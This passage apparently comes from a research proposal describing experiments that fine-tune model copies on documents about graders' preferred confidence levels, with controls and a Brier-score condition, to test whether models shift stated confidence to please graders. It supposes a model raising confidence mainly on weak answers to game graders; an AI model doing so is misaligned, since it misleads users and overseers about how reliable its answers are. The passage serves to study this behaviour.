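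The extra training on thousands of documents about confidence might itself change how any model expresses confidence, and so distort the results. To control for this, researchers could train some copies on documents in which users want a different level of confidence from the one an EU law requires, and graders have no preference. Tests on questions of varying difficulty would show whether a model that believes graders want boldness raises its stated confidence equally for all answers or mainly for weak ones.

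Another copy could learn that graders use a Brier score, which rewards honest probabilities. A model that adapts to its grader would then have a reason to report its confidence accurately. The probabilities it reports might be closer to its private confidence than anything it states when it believes graders prefer boldness or doubt.
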